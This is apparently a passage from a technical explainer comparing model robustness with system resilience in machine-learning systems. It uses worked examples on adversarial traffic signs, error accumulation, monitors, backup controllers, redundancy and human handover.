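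Wang and colleagues suspected the cars' memory was partly responsible. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker usually drops an object from memory within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect the sign.

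Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without this kind of memory resisted every attack and the two successful attacks fooled a car that had it. Many of the other attacks may have failed because they transferred poorly from the public detectors to the cars' own software.

The sample was also small. Three failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The slow tests gave the cars more chances to detect the sign, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30. By contrast, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions.

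### Errors that persist or accumulate

The memory that protects a car against missed signs makes false signs more dangerous, because a single false detection can stay in memory until the car has passed the false sign's supposed position. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack works half the time on each. The attack has a 0.1% chance of hiding a real sign all ten times, but a 99.9% chance of making a false sign appear at least once. Wang and colleagues prove that, with such a memory, hiding a sign is never easier than creating a false one. When they recalculated published results for hiding attacks, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

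In other systems, errors add up. A vehicle without satellite navigation can estimate its position by summing its measured speed over time. If the measured speed is always 0.1 metres per second too high, the position estimate is off by 360 metres after an hour. If the speed error instead takes a new random value every second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, the errors mostly cancel and the estimate is typically off by about 6 metres after an hour. A small but constant bias in a model's output can therefore do more harm than larger random errors.

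A feedback loop can also appear robust while an error grows. In Åström's example, the controller cancels an unstable process's instability only in the equations. A constant disturbance of 0.001 on the process input produces a deviation that grows exponentially and reaches about 11 after ten units of time, even though the output follows commands smoothly and S never exceeds 1. Åström therefore recommends checking the response to disturbances and sensor noise as well as to commands.

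A controller that learns by imitating another controller can also make a mistake that takes it into states absent from its training data. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step while it is in familiar states. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, a run of 100 steps contains one bad step on average. The average rises to 37 bad steps if it never recovers from the first mistake. A test on recorded states would give both controllers the same error rate, because the recordings do not change in response to the controller's actions.

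## Resilience when a model fails

Resilience is a system's ability to contain a failure, keep an acceptable level of service and recover. Two controllers that make mistakes equally often can do very different amounts of harm if only one of them recovers. Resilience is a property of the whole system, so a system can be resilient even if its model is not robust. Some other definitions of resilience overlap with robustness.

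### Definitions of resilience

The ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster the system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience separately, as the ability to absorb disturbance while the relationships within the system persist.

Holling's main example is the forest of eastern Canada and the spruce budworm. This insect is usually very rare there but has had six major outbreaks since the early 1700s. Each outbreak destroys much of the balsam fir in the mature forest. Between outbreaks, the fir crowds the spruce and birch, which would eventually disappear if the insect never returned. The forest is therefore highly unstable, and he argues that this instability makes it resilient.

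A resilient system can have limits. Holling describes grassland where heavy grazing lets trees and shrubs take over. Once the trees are dense enough to use up most of the moisture, removing the cattle no longer brings back the grass. CASCADIS's glossary entry *resilience* distinguishes two later meanings. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can take before it moves to a different stable state, and engineering resilience is the time it needs to return afterward.

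Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* defines resilience as the persistence of dependability when facing changes. These changes can be functional, environmental or technological, may be unforeseen, and can take seconds or years. He reserves the term "robustness" for external faults and notes that engineers had mostly used "resilient" as a synonym for "fault tolerant". By his definition, a classifier with a backup for camera failures is fault tolerant, but to be resilient, the system must also remain dependable through changes such as a switch to newer cameras.

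Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, sorts the competing uses into four groups:

- Rebound: the system returns to normal after a shock.
- Robustness: "resilience" is simply another word for it.
- Graceful extensibility: the system can stretch when a surprise takes it to the edge of what it can handle.
- Sustained adaptability: the system keeps its ability to adapt as conditions change over time.

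Woods's work concentrates on the third, graceful extensibility. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance beyond the system's limits. An emergency department shows graceful extensibility when it calls in staff and changes its priorities after a mass accident.

Systems engineering now uses a broader definition of resilience. Brtis, Cureton and colleagues report in *System Resilience* that a working group of INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, defines it as the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity. A system can achieve this by avoiding the adversity, withstanding it or recovering from it. A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2024) adds that the capability required under adversity may differ from the capability normally required. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, likewise allows degraded operation as long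 as essential functions continue and the system recovers in time for its mission.

### When "resilience" means resistance to attack

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "resilient" against attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Many of the methods machine-learning researchers use to meet such a requirement, such as adversarial training, make a model harder to fool but add no means of recovery. In their survey *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, Bayram and Ahmed (2024) distinguish robustness, which they define as accurate predictions on noisy or adversarial data, from resilience, which they define as recovery from disruptions such as hardware failures and software bugs.

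Using "resilience" for both a model's resistance to attack and a system's ability to handle the model's errors can lead a buyer to choose the wrong system. Suppose one supplier's classifier resists 75% of attacks, but the system around it cannot detect the errors caused by the other 25%. A second supplier's classifier resists only 50%, but other components catch four fifths of its errors and switch the system to a safe mode. Undetected errors occur in 25% of attacks on the first system and 10% of attacks on the second. A buyer who compares only the "resilience" of the two models would choose the first.

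Security engineers have a practical reason for the distinction. According to Dark Reading's *NIST Cyber Resiliency Framework Extended to Include Critical Infrastructure Controls*, NIST's approach assumes that an attacker has already entered the system or eventually will. Planning therefore starts with limiting the damage, which a robust-accuracy score does not measure.

### Four nested regions

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, draw the relation between robustness and resilience as a set of nested regions:

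1. In the innermost region, conditions are normal and the model delivers the expected service.
2. In the next, conditions are outside the normal range, but the model still works because it is robust.
3. Further out, the model fails, but other parts of the system prevent a system failure.
4. Beyond that, the system fails too.

A car approaching a stop sign can pass through all four. The detector recognises the sign in clear daylight and in light rain. In heavier rain it misses the sign in some frames, but the tracker retains it from earlier frames and the car stops. If the detector misses the sign until the car is too close to stop, the car drives past it.

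The white paper uses "resilience" as a synonym for fault tolerance, a narrower meaning than Laprie's. It considers two kinds of fault during operation, adversarial inputs and conditions that differ from those in training. Better training enlarges the second region, while monitors and backups enlarge the third. Improving the model may therefore not move the outer limit, if the conditions that make the whole system fail are unrelated to the model.

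The drawing can mislead readers who take distance from the centre as the size of a perturbation. For the linear model with 10,000 inputs and a score of 0.5, random noise of 0.1 per pixel almost never changes the label, but a computed change of 0.006 per pixel does. The region where this model works therefore has holes close to its centre, and an engineer needs a separate set of regions for each kind of disturbance.

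### Measuring lost service

The nested regions do not show how long a failure lasts. For communities hit by earthquakes, Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003 to add up the lost service until recovery:

loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from the start of the disruption to full recovery

Q(t) is the quality of service at time t, as a percentage of normal. A smaller loss means a more resilient system.

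Suppose two depots each use a camera and a classifier to sort parcels, and a new label design causes the classifier to make errors. In depot A, sorting stops for one hour and then resumes at full speed. The loss of service is 100 × 1 = 100 percentage-point hours. In depot B, staff sort by hand at 60% of the normal rate for two hours, and then the rate rises steadily to 100% over another hour. The loss is 40 × 2 + ½ × 40 × 1 = 100 percentage-point hours, the same as in depot A.

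The two cases differ if the depot has to sort at least half its normal volume, for example to deliver medicines. Depot B meets this requirement for all three hours and depot A for only two. Brtis and colleagues list measures that show this difference, including the maximum depth of an outage. They suggest that an engineer who can choose only one measure use the expected availability of the required capability, which weights each scenario by its probability. Over the three hours of this one scenario, availability is 67% for depot A and 100% for depot B.

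The measured loss depends on how service is defined. In depot C, the classifier sends 30% of the parcels to the wrong towns for ten hours before anybody notices. The loss is zero if Q counts all parcels sorted, because Q stays at 100%, but it is 30 × 10 = 300 if Q counts only parcels sorted correctly. That is three times the loss in the depot that stopped completely. Models often keep running while giving wrong results, because a classifier returns a label for any picture, so early detection can matter more than fast repair.

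### Detecting inputs outside the operating domain

The simplest monitors check whether each input lies within its permitted range. Delseny and colleagues describe two more ambitious kinds. One raises an alarm when the distribution of recent inputs and outputs differs too much from the distribution during training. The other records which combinations of a network's units are active during training and reports unfamiliar combinations. According to the white paper, both are still being researched and their reliability is not guaranteed.

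A monitor of this kind needs a description or examples of the operating domain, an alarm threshold and a safe response. The threshold is difficult to set because unfamiliar inputs are usually rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 pictures a day, 100 of them from outside the domain. A monitor that catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest produces 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor also misses more unfamiliar pictures.

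Comparing distributions also takes time, because one unusual image barely changes the statistics of the last thousand. This kind of monitor is suitable for detecting that a camera is slowly getting dirty, but not for stopping a car in front of a single unfamiliar obstacle.

Adversarial examples can pass a monitor because they may look normal by every measure it checks. In the linear model's picture, half of the pixels are 0.51 and half are 0.50. The computed change of 0.006 turns these values into 0.504 and 0.506. The average brightness stays at 0.505 and every pixel is within its range, but the label changes. A monitor that also checks contrast would detect a difference, but an attacker who knows about this check can look for a change that does not affect contrast. Defences that relied on masked gradients failed in the same way once attackers took them into account.

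### A simple backup controller

In computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex design, a complex controller runs the system as long as a simple one could still take over safely. Delseny and colleagues cite an adaptation for neural networks. It consists of the neural controller, a less capable controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a decision block that switches between them.

Whatever the cause of the network's failure, the decision block only has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the decision block checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, it has to allow for the worst command the network could give before the next check. If that command is to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared,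 the car covers 2 metres before the next check and then needs 41.2 metres to stop. The decision block must therefore switch if the obstacle is closer than about 43 metres.

The design needs correct assumptions about the vehicle. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 3 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 67 metres, so a switch at 43 metres comes too late. The design also needs a distance measurement from a source that does not fail together with the network. If the same camera and detector supply both the network and the decision block, an obstacle they miss never triggers the switch. A separate radar would remove this weakness.

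Third, a simple controller must exist. A simple controller can handle braking, but Delseny and colleagues note that engineers generally use machine learning for tasks that no other method does as well. A medical classifier has no small, verified substitute that can classify the same scans, so the backup must do something easier, such as putting the scan in a radiologist's queue.

Engineers can prove that a backup works when the problem is small. In Sasaki and colleagues' 2026 comparison, verification tools proved that a neural controller keeps a car at a safe distance, but they could not settle the full spacecraft-docking task. A conventional backup is often easier to analyse than a neural controller, but the proof still depends on the equations of motion.

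### Redundancy and shared failures

Engineers also protect systems by using several components for the same task. A system with two components can detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state, and one with three can follow the majority and keep working.

Suppose that three classifiers answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

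3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, about one thirty-fourth of the error rate of a single classifier.

Now suppose that whenever one classifier is wrong, each of the others is wrong half the time. Any given pair then fails together in 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of cases, which makes the majority wrong. The error rate is therefore at least 0.5%, nearly 17 times as high as with independent errors. It is exactly 0.5% if the third classifier always fails when the other two do. If all three never fail together, the three pairs fail on different inputs and the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time, more often than a single classifier.

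In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in ordinary software. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case much more often than independence would predict. People working separately can make the same mistake because some cases are hard for everyone.

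Another likely reason classifiers share errors is that they learn the same fragile features. Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial example computed for one network often fools another, even if the second network learned from a different part of the data. The attacks that Li, Zhao and colleagues computed on public image encoders also fooled commercial models.

However, an attack that works on one model is far from certain to work on another. Wang and colleagues' attacks on commercial cars mostly failed. The transfer rate varies with how similar the models are and how much effort the attacker makes.

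A low transfer rate also doesn't make a vote safe against an attacker who knows all the models. For example, three linear models might each have 10,000 weights of ±0.01, with the signs chosen at random for each model, and all give the same picture a score of 0.5. A computed change of 0.006 per pixel flips the first model's decision but moves the other two scores by only about 0.006. The models' errors under random noise are also nearly independent. However, any two of the models have the same sign at about 5,000 pixels. Changing those pixels by slightly more than 0.01 lowers both scores by more than 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.5, which flips two of the three votes. The vote therefore only doubles the change per pixel that the attacker needs, to about two and a half brightness levels.

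Delseny and colleagues list five ways to make components dissimilar. The last column gives examples of what the components may still have in common:

| What differs | Protects against | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Corruption of one training set; noise | Fragile features that occur in both sets |
| Kind of model | Weaknesses of one kind of model | Errors in the common training data |
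| Software framework | Faults in one framework | The weights, and so the same wrong labels |
| Sensors | Local weaknesses of the model | Scenes that are difficult for every sensor |
| Hardware | Hardware failures | The weights, and so the same wrong labels |

According to the white paper, estimating how far such differences prevent shared failures is an open problem. The same problem arises with language models. A vote among three models from one company could be unanimous simply because they share training data and methods.

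If an answer is easy to check, a vote may be unnecessary. In the 2025 verification contest, a vote could have favoured two tools that both reported false proofs. A third tool's counterexample was enough to refute them, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Most classifiers' answers can't be checked this way, because a label comes without evidence that it is right.

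### Handing over to a person

People are a common last resort because they can recognise situations that nobody planned for. To take over, they need a warning, enough information to understand the situation, and time. If a driver takes five seconds to look up, grasp what is happening and take the wheel, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 67 metres. The simulated car in the stop-sign experiments needed about 15 metres to stop from that speed. Automatic braking can therefore work when a handover would come too late.

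Brtis and colleagues list a remedy called a neutral state, in which operators can safely do nothing until they have decided what to do. A delivery robot can enter this state by stopping on the pavement and waiting for instructions. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its designers have to provide an automatic mode that flies it safely while the pilots work out the problem.

The number of requests also matters. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses "saturation" for the point at which current demands have used up a system's capacity to respond. Suppose a remote operator needs two minutes per request and supervises 20 vehicles, each of which sends one request an hour. The operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. In fog, each vehicle sends three requests an hour, for a total of 60, but the operator can handle only 30. The queue grows by 30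 requests an hour. An average over ordinary days would not reveal this weakness, because the same fog affects all the vehicles at once.

A person's response is also hard to include in a proof. In the 2026 comparison, the safety proofs for an aircraft collision-avoidance system covered fewer cases when the simulated pilot chose the least helpful permitted response. That simulated pilot still followed the system's advice, but a real pilot may misread or ignore it.

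### Can system resilience replace model robustness?

One reason to rely on the system is that robust training has progressed slowly. The best CIFAR-10 model in the July 2026 results still fails on a quarter of the pictures under standard attacks, and small changes are only one of many causes of error. A backup brake works regardless of why the detector failed. Delseny and colleagues accept this reasoning and regard resilience as necessary for systems that use machine learning, particularly because some models withstand adversarial attacks poorly.

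However, every safeguard can handle only so many errors, and a fragile model produces more of them. Suppose a model is wrong on one ordinary input in 1,000 and the rest of the system catches 99% of the errors. Then one input in 100,000 causes an uncaught error. If an attacker can make the model fail on 25% of inputs, the system has to catch 99.996% of the errors to keep the rate of uncaught errors the same. The monitors described in the white paper are not guaranteed to catch that many, and the attacker may be able to fool them too.

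Safeguards also give attackers a new target. Someone who cannot make a car crash may still be able to stop it in the middle of a motorway by triggering its safe mode. Even without an attacker, frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the warnings or switch the monitor off. The white paper therefore also lists models that are "robust by design" as a research goal, so that less depends on the system around them.

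How far resilience can replace robustness depends on the application. Maintenance staff who use a network like the one in the ForMuLA study of bearing life can return to fixed inspection intervals if its output looks implausible. They have a simple alternative and plenty of time, so good monitoring can make up for much of the model's sensitivity. When a car's network has to recognise a pedestrian in half a second, there is no time for a handover, and braking helps only if another sensor has detected the pedestrian. Without such a sensor, the pedestrian's safety depends on the model's robustness.
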